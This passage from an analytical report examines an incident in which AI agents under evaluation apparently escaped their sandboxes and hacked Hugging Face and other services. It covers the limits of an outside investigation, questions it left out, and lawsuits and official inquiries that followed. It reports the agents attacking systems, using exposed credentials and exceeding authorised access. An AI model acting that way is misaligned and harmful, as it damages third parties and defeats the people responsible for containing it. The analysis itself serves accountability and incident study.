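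It is much harder to say who within OpenAI deserves blame. The person who advised against stopping the run on 27 June may not have known about the events in May, and the leaders who restarted the evaluation may not have known about either. This looks like the problem of many hands. To judge fairly, we would need to see the alerts, the messages between staff and the reasons for restarting, which OpenAI has not published in full.

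### Whether the outside investigation was independent

Critics could cite the investigation's terms as evidence that it was not independent. OpenAI set the period under review, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information except the work's general scope and terms. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made changes in response. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

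Wijk and colleagues reply that they took no payment apart from the free credits, and that they stand by their conclusions. They say that, except where noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. But they admit that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this conflict of interest affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

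The researchers deserve credit for admitting this, but readers cannot tell which decisions it affected. The report also shows signs of independence. The researchers disagree with OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive, and their finding about altered transcripts is less favorable to OpenAI than the company's own. They kept asking for better data and got it.

The researchers seem to have been independent in their analysis but not in their access or scope. These limits matter less for questions about the agents' behaviour, because the researchers had a large and fairly complete set of records. They matter much more for questions about OpenAI's responsibility, because the agreement excluded the safeguards and the company's response. The report does not clear OpenAI on those points, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

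The investigation was also narrower than one that METR had proposed earlier for incidents of this kind. The first six of the seven questions closely resemble questions in that proposal, but the agreement left out three others:

- Was the behaviour part of a broader pattern?
- Would the agents have done something more harmful in different circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could developers correct it?

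The last of these questions is about the root cause. Answering it would require experiments on the model and details of its training, some of which OpenAI removed from the report. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. OpenAI had stopped using it on 25 July and moved it to restricted storage. That was a sensible way to prevent another incident, but it also stopped investigators from changing one condition at a time to see what made the agents attack. OpenAI kept the model, so it could still allow such experiments in a properly isolated environment.

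A future agreement could avoid some of these problems if a regulator or an industry body, instead of the company under investigation, chose the investigators and set the questions. The company would still need to protect trade secrets and details that might help attackers, but someone outside it could decide which redactions were justified.

### What came to light later

On 28 July, OpenAI said that it had so far found no other activity by its models as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face, though it mentioned a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that further incidents have since become public, including a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and attacks on Australian government websites. The excluded question of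 whether there was a broader pattern now looks like one of the most important.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Unlike the researchers, the attorney general does not need OpenAI to agree to the questions. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

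Schneier asks why the government has not charged OpenAI under the federal anti-hacking law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program onto the internet deliberately, while nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to leave their sandboxes.

On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST claims that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident, and bases its case on the state's unfair competition and anti-hacking laws. It is seeking an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the court does not appear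 to have ruled yet.

The complaint cites California's AB 316, which bars the defence that the AI acted on its own, but LASST must still show what people at OpenAI knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The transcripts will be of limited use in proving that allegation, because they show the agents' reasoning, not what OpenAI's staff knew. Better evidence would be the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and whatever staff wrote to each other before restarting the evaluation. OpenAI could answer that it fixed the weaknesses it had found and honestly believed the agents were contained. LASST could reply that OpenAI, having just lost control of an internal service to these agents, should have checked how they were communicating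 before running them again. That would be a strong argument for negligence, but it may not prove knowledge.
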